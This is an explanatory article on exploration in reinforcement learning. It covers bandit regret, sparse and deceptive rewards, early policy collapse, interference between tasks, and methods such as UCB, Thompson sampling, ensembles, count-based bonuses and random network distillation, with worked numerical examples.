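# Exploration in reinforcement learning and how human feedback can steer an agent toward unexplored behaviour

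## What exploration means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. Nobody gives the agent a list of correct actions, so it won't learn a good behaviour unless it tries it. Exploration means trying behaviours to find out how well they work. Agents are often bad at it, and people can help by showing them the task, taking over the controls, scoring or comparing their attempts, or giving hints.

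### States, actions, rewards and values

In a simple example, an agent must get through a corridor three steps long. At each step it faces two doors, one leading a step further and the other back to the start. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far end and 0 for everything else. It does not know beforehand which doors lead forward.

The agent's position in the corridor is its state, and opening one of the two doors is an action. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its next action. A rollout is one complete attempt, which here lasts until the agent reaches the far end or runs out of time. The rewards of a rollout add up to its return, and most algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay:

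$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy that always opens the right door, the value is 1 at the last position, 0.9 at the middle one and 0.81 at the start. Opening the wrong door at the last position is worth only 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73, because the agent has to walk the whole corridor again. The agent can therefore use values to choose the right door even at steps that give no reward.

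However, the agent has to learn those numbers, and it can only do so by working backwards from the reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar task with three squares in a column, a dead end at the top and a reward at the bottom. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action $a$ in each state $s$, starting at zero. The first rollout raises the estimate for the final step to 1, the second raises the estimate for the step before it to 0.9, and the third raises the one before that to 0.81. If no rollout had reached the bottom, every estimate would have stayed at zero, no matter how many rollouts the agent ran.

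### Learning from one's own behaviour or from someone else's

Q-learning changes its estimate after each step by the rule

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. The maximum in the middle assumes that the best known action comes next, whatever the agent really does. A close relative, SARSA, uses the value of the action that the current policy actually takes. SARSA therefore learns how good the present policy is, including its exploratory blunders, while Q-learning can work out the value of the best policy from the records of a clumsy one.

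On-policy methods learn only from the current policy's rollouts, while off-policy methods can also learn from other data, such as rollouts from older versions of the agent, the logs of another system or, as Murphy notes, human demonstrations. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, classes Q-learning as off-policy for this reason. PPO, a popular method that adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, is on-policy, so it can't use a recording of a person doing the task without modification.

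Off-policy learning lets an agent learn from actions chosen by a different policy, but some policy still has to explore. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy when it stores a separate value in a table for each pair of state and action, but the proof requires data that cover every pair repeatedly. Off-policy learning can also become unstable when a neural network replaces the table and the algorithm builds its targets from its own estimates, as is usual in practice.

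### The two-armed bandit and regret

The conflict between trying things and using what one already knows appears even in a two-armed bandit, a task named after slot machines in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, or arms. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and both give 0 otherwise. Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best given what the agent knows. Exploration means trying an arm whose result is uncertain, in order to find a better one.

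The exploration-exploitation dilemma exists because the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of an algorithm that always picks the first arm and so can't find out that the second is better. The textbook contrasts this with an investor who buys one stock a day but can see the price changes of all the others, and so doesn't need to buy a stock to learn about it.

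Suppose a learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the higher average reward, a strategy known as greedy. Its first two pulls have four possible outcomes.

| Arm A | Arm B | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays | fails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | pulls A for ever |
| fails | pays | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | pulls B for ever |
| fails | fails | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | tries on until one arm pays, then pulls that one for ever |
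| pays | pays | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | switches for a while, then settles on either |

In the top row, B's average stays at 0 because the learner never pulls B again. A's average may fall towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because A has given a reward at least once. So there is a 20% chance that one unlucky pull makes the learner abandon the better arm permanently. The true failure rate is higher. If the learner breaks ties by tossing a coin, it ends on A in 5 out of 11 cases in the third row, which adds 9 percentage points, and the bottom row adds some more.

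Regret measures what such mistakes cost. It is the gap between the reward of always pulling the best arm and the reward that the learner can expect. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, write it as

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{A_t}\Big]$$

where $T$ is the number of pulls, $\mu^*$ the success rate of the best arm and $\mu_{A_t}$ that of the arm pulled at time $t$. A learner stuck on A loses 0.1 per pull, or 100 successes in every thousand pulls. Averaged over lucky and unlucky runs, the top row alone costs 20 per thousand. That loss never tapers off, so regret grows in a straight line with time, and researchers count a bandit algorithm as a failure when this happens. Jedor and colleagues use arms of 0.9 and 0.1 for their own example, where the same accident has a probability of only 0.01 but costs 0.8 per pull.

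More pulls of A would not help the stuck learner, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) explain why in general in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. They define a decoy as an alternative set of success rates, consistent with everything the learner knows in advance, in which a worse arm keeps its true rate but is the best arm. Here, A at 0.5 and B at 0.2 is a decoy, and even a million pulls of A could not distinguish it from the true rates. They prove that wherever a decoy exists, greedy has some chance (possibly a very small one) of staying on that worse arm forever. If the learner knew that the two rates add up to 1.1, learning A's rate would reveal B's, so no decoy would exist and greedy would work well.

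Jedor and colleagues show that a greedy algorithm can still beat algorithms that explore on purpose when there are many arms and the run is fairly short, because disappointing first pulls make it switch arms until it finds one of many good ones. This argument depends on good options being plentiful, whereas in the corridor only one of many sequences of doors leads to a reward.

Regret also includes the loss from every poor choice the agent makes while learning. This is appropriate for medical trials, the original application of bandits, because each exploratory treatment is given to a patient. For an agent that trains in a simulator before being deployed, the quality of the final policy may be all that matters. Exploration then has much less of a downside, though it still takes computing time and human attention.

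### What exploration is not

Exploration does not require randomness, although people often confuse the two. An agent that pulls every arm ten times in strict rotation is exploring. Random behaviour can also teach an agent nothing, as when it already knows both success rates exactly and still tosses a coin to choose between the arms. Randomness is an easy way to make an agent try something new, but it is wasteful to the extent that it repeats what the agent already knows.

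Exploration is also distinct from generalisation. Exploration determines which experience the agent collects, whereas generalisation is how well a policy copes with situations missing from that experience. Murphy gives the example of a video game that builds a new level at random for each attempt, so the agent must carry over what it learned on earlier levels. An agent may search one level exhaustively and still do badly on the next. The two interact, however, because an agent that stores a separate number for every state and action has to try each pair, while a neural network can guess at untried pairs from similar ones, though those guesses may be wrong.

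### Where exploration comes from by default

The simplest exploration rule is $\varepsilon$-greedy, under which the agent takes the action that looks best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a uniformly random one with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two arms, the arm that looks worse still gets about 5% of the pulls, so the unlucky learner in the top row of the table would keep trying arm B and eventually discover its mistake.

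The drawback is that the agent never stops exploring, so even after it has correctly identified B, it still spends 5% of its pulls on A and loses 5 successes per thousand pulls. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) notes that a constant $\varepsilon$ guarantees no better than linear growth in regret, and that shrinking $\varepsilon$ over time gives much better bounds. However, an earlier empirical comparison that it cites found no practical gain from shrinking $\varepsilon$.

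Another weakness appears in tasks with many steps. The agent takes one random step and then immediately returns to its usual behaviour, so it rarely gets far from it. Murphy calls this dithering. One fix is to repeat each random action for a random number of steps. This helps when the agent has to move a long way in one direction, but it would do little in a corridor where the right door changes from step to step.

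In many agents the policy itself is random, so they need no separate share of random actions. The policy gives each action a probability and draws from those probabilities, which is how a language model picks its next piece of text. Such an agent explores as long as its probabilities stay spread out, but training tends to narrow them because each update moves probability towards actions that did well. Once an action's probability falls close to zero, it stops appearing in the rollouts, so the agent no longer receives rewards that could make the action more likely again.

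Designers commonly counter this with an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

The entropy is 0.69 for an even split between two actions and 0.06 for a split of 99 to 1. The designer adds $\tau$ times the entropy to the reward the policy maximises, so concentrating on fewer actions is worthwhile only if the extra reward exceeds $\tau$ times the lost entropy. For a bandit, the best policy chooses each arm with probability proportional to $\exp(r(a)/\tau)$, where $r(a)$ is the arm's average reward. The agent pulls B 73% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$, and at $\tau = 0.01$ it pulls A only about once in 22,000 tries.

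The same formula can also be used on its own to choose actions. This is called Boltzmann exploration, and Murphy compares it with $\varepsilon$-greedy. When the estimated rewards of two actions are 4.9 and 5.1, $\varepsilon$-greedy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ picks the weaker action 5% of the time, while the Boltzmann rule with $\tau = 1$ picks it 45% of the time. When the estimates are 1 and 9, $\varepsilon$-greedy still picks the weaker action 5% of the time, while the Boltzmann rule almost never does.

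Both rules ignore how much evidence supports an estimate. The unlucky learner, for example, has estimates of 0.5 for A and 0 for B. At $\tau = 0.1$ the Boltzmann rule returns to B about once in 150 pulls, whether the zero came from one failure or ten thousand. Methods that account for the evidence include exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and posterior sampling, in which the agent acts on a guess drawn at random from the possibilities consistent with its data.

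### The two jobs of a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward defines which behaviour is best and guides the agent's search for it. These two roles are easy to confuse because one signal serves both in simple tasks.

In the corridor, a reward of 1 at the far end ranks the behaviours correctly, since no policy beats the one that opens the right door every time. But the reward can't guide the search until the agent has reached the end at least once. Murphy likewise notes that a sparse reward, one that is zero on almost every rollout, can be entirely correct and still be hard to optimise.

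The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Suppose a designer gives the agent an extra reward of 0.5 for each step forward. This guides the agent from its first right door onwards, but it also changes which behaviour is best. Walking straight to the end earns a discounted return of about 2.2, while taking two steps forward, deliberately opening a wrong door and starting over earns about 3.5 if the agent can repeat this indefinitely.

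Human feedback can help define an agent's goal or guide its exploration. A person who watches finished attempts and picks the better one helps define what the agent should aim for. A person who walks the corridor once while the agent records it shows where the reward is, without necessarily changing how the reward is defined. A remark such as "that position looks promising, search from there" can also leave the definition unchanged, provided that the designer uses it only to choose where the agent searches and trains the policy on a separate signal.

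Wrong human judgements do different damage depending on whether they define the goal or only direct the search. If they define the goal, a better search only takes the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner. If they only direct the search, the agent wastes time in the wrong part of the corridor, but the true reward can still correct it later. As the bandit example showed, this correction happens only if the agent keeps some chance of trying actions the judgements didn't favour.

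## Why agents fail to find good behaviour on their own

An agent can keep trying new actions throughout training and still never find a good behaviour. The reward may be too rare for the agent to find, or it may lead the agent away from good behaviour. The agent may also stop varying its behaviour too soon, or progress on one part of a task may hinder progress on the rest. An agent can have several of these problems at once, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

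### Sparse reward over a long sequence

Take the corridor again, but with N steps instead of three. Suppose the agent gets exactly N choices per rollout, so that one wrong door spoils the attempt. Until it has seen a reward it has no reason to prefer either door, so it picks each with probability 1/2. The choices are independent, and the chance that all of them are right is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N = 2^{-N}$$

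The expected number of rollouts before the first success is $1/P = 2^N$.

| Steps in the corridor | Expected rollouts | Time at 1,000 rollouts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 12 days |

Longer rollouts don't help. Even if the agent can continue after a wrong door, it has to open $2^{N+1}-2$ doors on average to get N right ones in a row, or about two billion for N = 30. Its estimates all stay at zero until then. With a fairly weak preference for the right doors, picking correctly 90% of the time, the agent would get through 30 steps about once in 24 rollouts, but it can't learn that preference from a reward it has never received.

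Language models are trained with the same kind of reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes training as typically giving zero for every intermediate piece of text and a score only at the end of the answer.

The exponential growth comes from how the agent searches, not from the corridor itself. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a task called deep-sea exploration. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure (a reward of 1) or a bomb (a reward of −1), with equal probability. The diver can reach it only by moving right at every step, and each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N. She knows all of this except what is in the chest and which of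 her two actions moves her right in each cell.

A diver who acts at random needs $2^N$ attempts on average. (The paper gives this as over a quintillion for N = 50, but $2^{50}$ is about 1.1 quadrillion.) A diver who remembers which action moved her right in a cell, and repeats it whenever she returns there, learns the action for at least one new cell per attempt. She needs at most N attempts and (N + 1)/2 on average. For N = 30, that average is 15.5 attempts, compared with about a billion for the random diver.

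Osband and colleagues call exploration deep when the agent considers what an action will let it learn several steps later. They compare this with three shallower strategies. An agent that only exploits never goes to the chest, since the chest is worth zero on average and moving toward it incurs a penalty. An agent that explores only for immediate information also fails to reach it, because walking through familiar cells teaches it nothing new. An agent that randomly deviates from the best-looking action eventually reaches the chest, but the number of attempts it needs grows like $2^N$. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the simple remember-and-repeat strategy is specific to this puzzle. An agent that sees a video game screen can't keep a list of every possible image.

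In an experiment with N = 10, *Efficient Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested several agents for 10,000 rollouts each. They included a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly. Neither of these two ever found the treasure, although tossing a coin at every step would have found it about ten times. Bootstrapped DQN, which is designed for deep exploration, missed it in only 169 of its 10,000 rollouts. Sparse reward alone can't explain why DQN and A2C did worse than coin-tossing. The small penalty for moving right may be part of the reason, since it discourages agents from moving toward the treasure.

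### Deceptive reward

A reward is deceptive when small changes in behaviour that increase it lead the agent away from the best behaviour. This differs from a sparse reward, which gives the agent no direction.

Suppose the corridor has ten steps and the wrong door at the very start now pays 0.01 before it returns the agent to the same spot. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening that door over and over is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. Walking to the far end is worth $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, which is almost four times as much. (In a corridor of 23 steps or more the distant reward is worth less than 0.1, and staying put really is the best policy.)

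The agent will probably find the 0.01 reward within its first few tries, and Q-learning then works backwards from it as from any other reward. At the start, the agent comes to value the wrong door at 0.1 and the right door at 0.081. At the second position, it values the wrong door at 0.09, because that door leads back to the 0.01, and the right door at 0.081, because going through it delays the return by a step. So at each position, the agent estimates that moving towards the far end is slightly worse than taking the wrong door.

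An agent that always opens the door with the highest estimated value will now stay at the start for good. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ still opens the right door 5% of the time. If it has learned such values for the first five positions, it gets past all five with probability $0.05^5$, or once in 3.2 million tries. An agent that had learned nothing and chose at random would do it once in 32 tries. The trained agent's estimates are all consistent with what it has seen. A single visit to the far end would start to correct them, but its learned preferences make that visit 100,000 times less likely than random choice would.

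Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, tested agents on a chain of N states with this structure. The agent starts next to the near end, where, as *Variational Deep Q Network* (2017) specifies, the reward is 1/1000, against 1 at the far end. Osband and colleagues counted the task as learned after 100 rollouts with the best possible return, and give a lower bound for any shallow exploration strategy of

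$$99 + 2^{N-11}$$

expected rollouts. That comes to 611 for N = 20 and 524,387 for N = 30. Each algorithm got 2,000 rollouts, so from N = 22 onwards the bound exceeds the whole budget. Only bootstrapped DQN coped well with long chains. The comparison used just three random seeds, however, and when *Provable and Practical* (2023) ran the same kind of chain with 20 seeds and 100,000 training steps, bootstrapped DQN's performance dropped quickly as the chain got longer. Deep exploration is easier to define than to achieve with a neural network.

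Rewards can also be deceptive when nobody designed them to be. In *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated humanoid learned to earn reward by leaning forward, at an angle that made it fall over. Leaning is an improvement on standing still, but a small change to the lean doesn't produce walking. A second agent, trained to behave differently from its earlier versions, also leaned at first but later learned to walk.

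How often this happens depends on the task. Osband and colleagues note that in many Atari games, small rewards are always part of an optimal policy, and suggest that this may be why random deviations work so well there. They add that such methods would be hopeless in a game that gave a small reward for dying.

### Settling too early

Early settling happens when an agent reinforces the first behaviour that works until it hardly tries anything else. A better behaviour may be a single action away, and a few more tries would reveal it, but the agent no longer makes them. This differs from deception, where small departures from the agent's habit lower its score.

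Policy-gradient methods are prone to missing good behaviour. They draw an action from the policy, then raise or lower its probability according to the reward minus a baseline. This baseline is a reference level that designers normally introduce to reduce noise. For example, an agent might choose among three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. With a baseline of 0.5, pulling the 0.7 arm counts as a gain of 0.2, so the agent will pull it more often, but with a baseline of 0.85, the same pull counts as a loss of 0.15, and probability moves to the other arms.

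Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, ran this bandit from a starting policy that gives the best arm a probability of about 0.6% and the middle arm 12%. The agent therefore tends to find the middle arm, with its reward of 0.7, first. They tried baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below the one that minimises noise in the updates. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended on the best arm, while some with the lower one ended on the middle arm. The two baselines produce equally noisy updates, so noise can't explain the difference.

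Variation can disappear quickly even in a simpler case with two arms, which give rewards of 1 and 0. The baseline is −1, so even pulling the arm that gives 0 counts as a gain. If the agent starts with even odds and a step size of 0.5, pulling the worse arm three times in a row lowers the better arm's probability from 50% to 27%, then 16%, then 9%. About 31% of runs start this way, because each pull of the worse arm makes the next one more likely. In an experiment by Chung and colleagues with 100 runs of 200 steps each, the share of runs that locked onto the worse arm rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. They also prove that the agent has some chance of never choosing the better arm again.

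Whether early settling is permanent depends on the update rule. It can be permanent under the natural policy gradient, which makes larger changes when the chosen action was improbable and doesn't slow down enough as the policy becomes certain. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary policy gradient on a bandit reaches the best arm with probability 1, for any constant step size, provided no two arms have the same average reward. Its updates shrink as one action's probability approaches 1, so the agent never completely stops trying other actions.

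The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite time, though. In the worst case, the probability of trying another arm can fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of pulls. If that probability is exactly 1/t, the agent will try another arm only about seven times on average between its millionth pull and its billionth. Chung and colleagues found that the ordinary method could stay stuck near a bad policy in practice.

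The researchers saw similar behaviour in a multi-step task, a grid of four rooms with goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 in the two rooms next to the start and a goal worth 1 in the furthest room. Low baselines made the policy nearly deterministic early on, and the lowest left the agent with a policy that reached no goal. They argue that this happens because the current policy collects the data for its own next update. Mistaken estimates weren't the cause, since the agents had exact action values throughout. In the bandit setting, they prove that collecting data with a separate policy can fix the problem if that policy keeps trying every action often enough and the updates are suitably corrected.

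### Interference between tasks

Even an agent that keeps trying everything can get stuck if it has several tasks to learn. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes how progress on tasks that already bring reward slows progress on the others. For this to happen, improving at one task must make the network worse at another, and the agent must learn more slowly on tasks it does badly.

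Suppose one network has to handle two rooms. The left door pays 1 in the first room, and the right door pays 1 in the second. The network has a separate setting for each room, plus a shared leaning towards left or right that affects both. Every success in the first room pushes the shared leaning to the left, which hurts in the second. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in each room, and write $g_1$ for $J_1(1-J_1)$ and $g_2$ for $J_2(1-J_2)$. With very small steps and averaged updates, the first probability changes at the rate

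$$\dot J_1 = 2g_1^2 - g_1 g_2$$

and the second at the same rate with the indices swapped. The first term is the progress a room would make by itself, and the second is the damage from the other room.

When the agent's success rates are 50% in the first room and 10% in the second, its performance improves at a rate of 0.10 in the first and worsens at a rate of 0.006 in the second. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region. The harm to the second room fades once the agent has nearly mastered the first, but by then its performance in the second has dropped. The second room's own progress term is 0.016 at a success rate of 10% and only 0.0002 at 1%, about eighty times smaller, because an agent that rarely opens the right door rarely gets a reward to learn from. The overall score then stays flat for a long time, and an observer could easily think the agent has finished learning.

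The plateaus disappeared when the researchers either gave each room its own network or let a uniformly random policy collect the data. When one network learned the tasks for eight rooms, agents typically learned a few together and the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

The exact equations cover only the two-room case, and the extension to large networks rests partly on analogy. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that many complex systems show no such plateaus, perhaps because common engineering tricks happen to prevent them. *POPE* (2026) still applies the idea to language models to explain why training on a mixture of problems can stall on the hard ones.

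### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have long used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes its layout as three levels of 24 rooms each, arranged in a pyramid. The player earns no points until they get a key in the first room. To reach it, they must climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Walking off a platform or touching the skull is fatal, as *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. After getting the key, the player has to go back and use it on one of two doors.

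The 2015 DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A frame is one screen image, so this is more than a month of continuous play. The agent chose one of 18 actions every four frames, so it made about 50 million decisions.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) treats the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of passing each obstacle, as in the corridor. It reports that uniformly random actions bring a reward about once in half a million steps, which is about the number of doors a random agent in the corridor needs when N is 18. At that rate, random actions would have collected roughly a hundred keys in 50 million decisions. The DQN either found far fewer or failed to learn from those it found, and its final score doesn't show which. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language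 Guided Reinforcement Learning*, another algorithm, A3C, also scored 0 after more than 200 million frames, and the trained agent tended to die almost immediately. This suggests that an agent's learned habits can make a sparse reward harder to find.

Interference seems to matter further into the game. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, studied a later agent with an exploration bonus that got stuck at 6,600 points. When they trained a separate copy starting from where the original had stalled, the copy reached as much as 14,500. The original's stored experience already included situations beyond that point, so it had found new territory but couldn't learn from it without spoiling its play in earlier rooms.

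The comparison is imperfect because the copy also spends all its time past the point where the original gets stuck, while the original has to play its way there each time. But a separate measurement supports the same conclusion. Training on any one of the first five stretches of the game increased the network's prediction errors on all the others, whereas in the simpler game Pong, such training generally reduced errors elsewhere.

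### Which failures more computing would cure

More computing helps only a little when reward is sparse. Each doubling of the number of rollouts lets a random agent handle one more step of the corridor, so a thousandfold increase adds ten steps. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) reports that Gorila, a version of DQN spread over many machines, averaged 4.2 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Leaving the first room of that game earns about 400 points.

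Extra tries help even less when the reward is deceptive. In the corridor with the 0.01 reward at its start, each further step that the agent has learned to avoid multiplies the expected number of tries by 20, so a thousandfold increase in tries gets the agent little more than two steps further. Starting from scratch is no better, because each new run will most likely find the 0.01 first too.

Early settling is different because it often depends on luck. If 22% of runs settle on the worse arm, as in the two-armed experiment, the chance that five independent runs all do so is about 1 in 2,000, and the designer can keep the best one. Running a single stuck agent five times longer would achieve much less. Using several runs relies on a reasonable share of them turning out well, which a designer can't count on in a long corridor.

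When interference limits an agent, how the designer uses additional computing power also matters. Across the Atari games that Fedus and colleagues tested, doubling a standard agent's training time raised its score by a median of 3.3%, and doubling its network size raised it by 7.4%. Training a second network from the point where the first had stalled raised it by 25%.

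## How agents search without human help

An agent that only deviates at random from its usual behaviour rarely explores far, so most exploration methods have it seek something besides the task's reward, such as uncertainty, novelty or diversity. Uncertainty is how little the agent knows about how good an action is. Novelty is how little experience the agent has of a state. Diversity is how much the behaviours in a collection differ from one another.

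The three do not always coincide. After ten thousand pulls of a bandit arm, an agent knows the arm's average reward almost exactly, but the next reward is still random. If a corridor is repainted, every state looks new, but the agent may already know which doors to open. A hundred agents that have each seen every room may all follow the same route.

### Upper confidence bounds

The unlucky learner in the two-armed bandit gave up on arm B after one failure because it treated an average from one pull as if it were reliable. An upper confidence bound corrects this by scoring each arm at the top of the range that the evidence still allows. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the standard version, UCB1. It pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest value of

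$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $n_i$ the number of times the learner has pulled it, and $t$ the total number of pulls. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an arm's true average lies above this score is at most $1/t^4$ for given values of $t$ and $n_i$.

Suppose that A succeeds on every pull and B fails on its first. After five pulls of A and one of B, A scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85 and B scores 0 + 1.89 = 1.89, so UCB1 returns to B on the seventh pull even though A has never failed. If A had failed a few times, UCB1 would have returned to B sooner.

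Regret under UCB1 grows only with the logarithm of time. For two arms whose success rates differ by $\Delta$, it is at most $8\ln T/\Delta$ plus a small constant. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and a million pulls, this bound is about 1,100 lost successes, compared with 100,000 for a learner that always pulls the worse arm. The bound is uninformative for short runs. After a thousand pulls it is about 550, but a learner that always pulled the worse arm would have lost only 100.

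### Thompson sampling

Thompson (1933) proposed a different rule decades earlier. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate, draws one guess from each distribution, and pulls the arm with the highest guess. If it starts out treating all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then an arm with $s$ successes and $f$ failures has the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(s+1,\; f+1)$$

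After one success on A and one failure on B, the draw for B beats the draw for A with probability 1/6. If A's average then settles near 0.5 before B is pulled again, the probability rises to about 1/4, so the agent will soon try B again. If B had failed ten thousand times in a row, the probability would be practically zero. Under the Boltzmann rule, by contrast, the agent went back to B once in about 150 pulls, whether B had failed once or ten thousand times.

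### Uncertainty in deep networks

Neither formula works directly in a game with millions of possible screens, because the agent can't keep a separate count for each one. A common substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the data. The networks tend to agree where the agent has plenty of data, so the amount they disagree is a rough measure of uncertainty.

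In the corridor with a small reward for opening the wrong door at the start, five networks might value that door at 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.10, and the right door at 0.00, 0.05, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.03. The wrong door has the higher average, 0.10 against 0.08, but its spread (standard deviation) is under 0.01, while the right door's is 0.11. An agent that adds the spread to the average, as in *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017), takes the right door.

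Bootstrapped DQN is closer to Thompson sampling. It picks one network at random at the start of each rollout and follows it until the end. In the example, the third network gives the right door the highest value, so the agent takes that door in about one rollout in five. If that network does the same for the right doors further on, a single rollout takes the agent past all the positions it had learned to avoid. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent would need a separate random action at each of them.

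The ensemble method fails when the networks' predictions become too similar too early, which can easily happen if every rollout so far has returned zero. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pair each network in the ensemble with a second, random network that is never trained, and add the two outputs. Training cancels the random network's effect where the agent has data, but the effect remains in places the agent hasn't visited, so the ensemble's predictions still differ there.

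### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

The simplest way to seek novelty is to count visits. The agent adds an exploration bonus to the task's reward,

$$r^+ = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. A first visit earns $\beta$, and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. Because the bonus is part of the reward, Q-learning passes it backwards in the usual way. With a discount factor of 0.9, an unseen room that the agent would enter on its tenth step is worth $0.39\beta$ now, so the agent has a reason to cross nine familiar rooms to get there.

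In the 30-step corridor, an agent that follows the bonus perfectly tries each wrong door at most once. It therefore needs about 16 attempts on average, like the diver who remembered which action had moved her right.

A screen from a video game hardly ever repeats exactly, however, so nearly every count would be 1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with this in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* by deriving a pseudo-count from a density model, a program that assigns each screen a probability based on the screens before it. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and $\rho'$ the probability just afterwards. If the model behaved like a plain tally, $\rho$ would be $\hat N/\hat n$ and $\rho'$ would be $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$. Solving these two equations for the count gives

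$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.001 to 0.0015, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.00101, the pseudo-count is about 100, because the extra viewing barely changed the model. A screen the agent has never seen can therefore have a high pseudo-count if it resembles many that the agent has seen.

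Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found an easier method to run at scale and described it in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. One network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network trains on the screens that the agent visits, and its task is to produce the same numbers. It copies well on familiar screens and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus:

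$$b(s) = \lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$$

On Montezuma's Revenge, the same learning algorithm averaged 8,152 points with the bonus and 2,497 without it. On Pitfall, another game with very sparse rewards, the agent with the bonus averaged −3, compared with the usual human benchmark of 6,464.

### The noise trap

Some curiosity methods give the agent a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. This works if the errors come from inexperience, because they shrink as the agent learns. But errors can also come from chance. Suppose a lamp is on or off with equal probability at each step. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time, so the bonus for watching the lamp never falls. Bonuses for new rooms fade as the agent gets to know them, and eventually the lamp gives a larger bonus than anything else.

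Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined television that shows random pictures. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Agents with a prediction bonus learned to reach the goal far more slowly than they did without the television.

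*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method, which keeps only the features of a screen that help the agent work out which action it has just taken. This filters out leaves blowing in the wind, but not a television that the agent controls with a remote, because changing the channel is one of the agent's own actions.

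Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because its second network doesn't have to predict what happens next. It learns to match the random network's output, which is always the same for the same screen, so the bonus for watching a television with twenty channels fades as the channels repeat. Static is harder because it almost never repeats. A picture of just 100 black or white dots has $2^{100}$ versions, so a count of how often each one has appeared would almost never get past 1, and the bonus fades only if the second network learns to treat all static alike.

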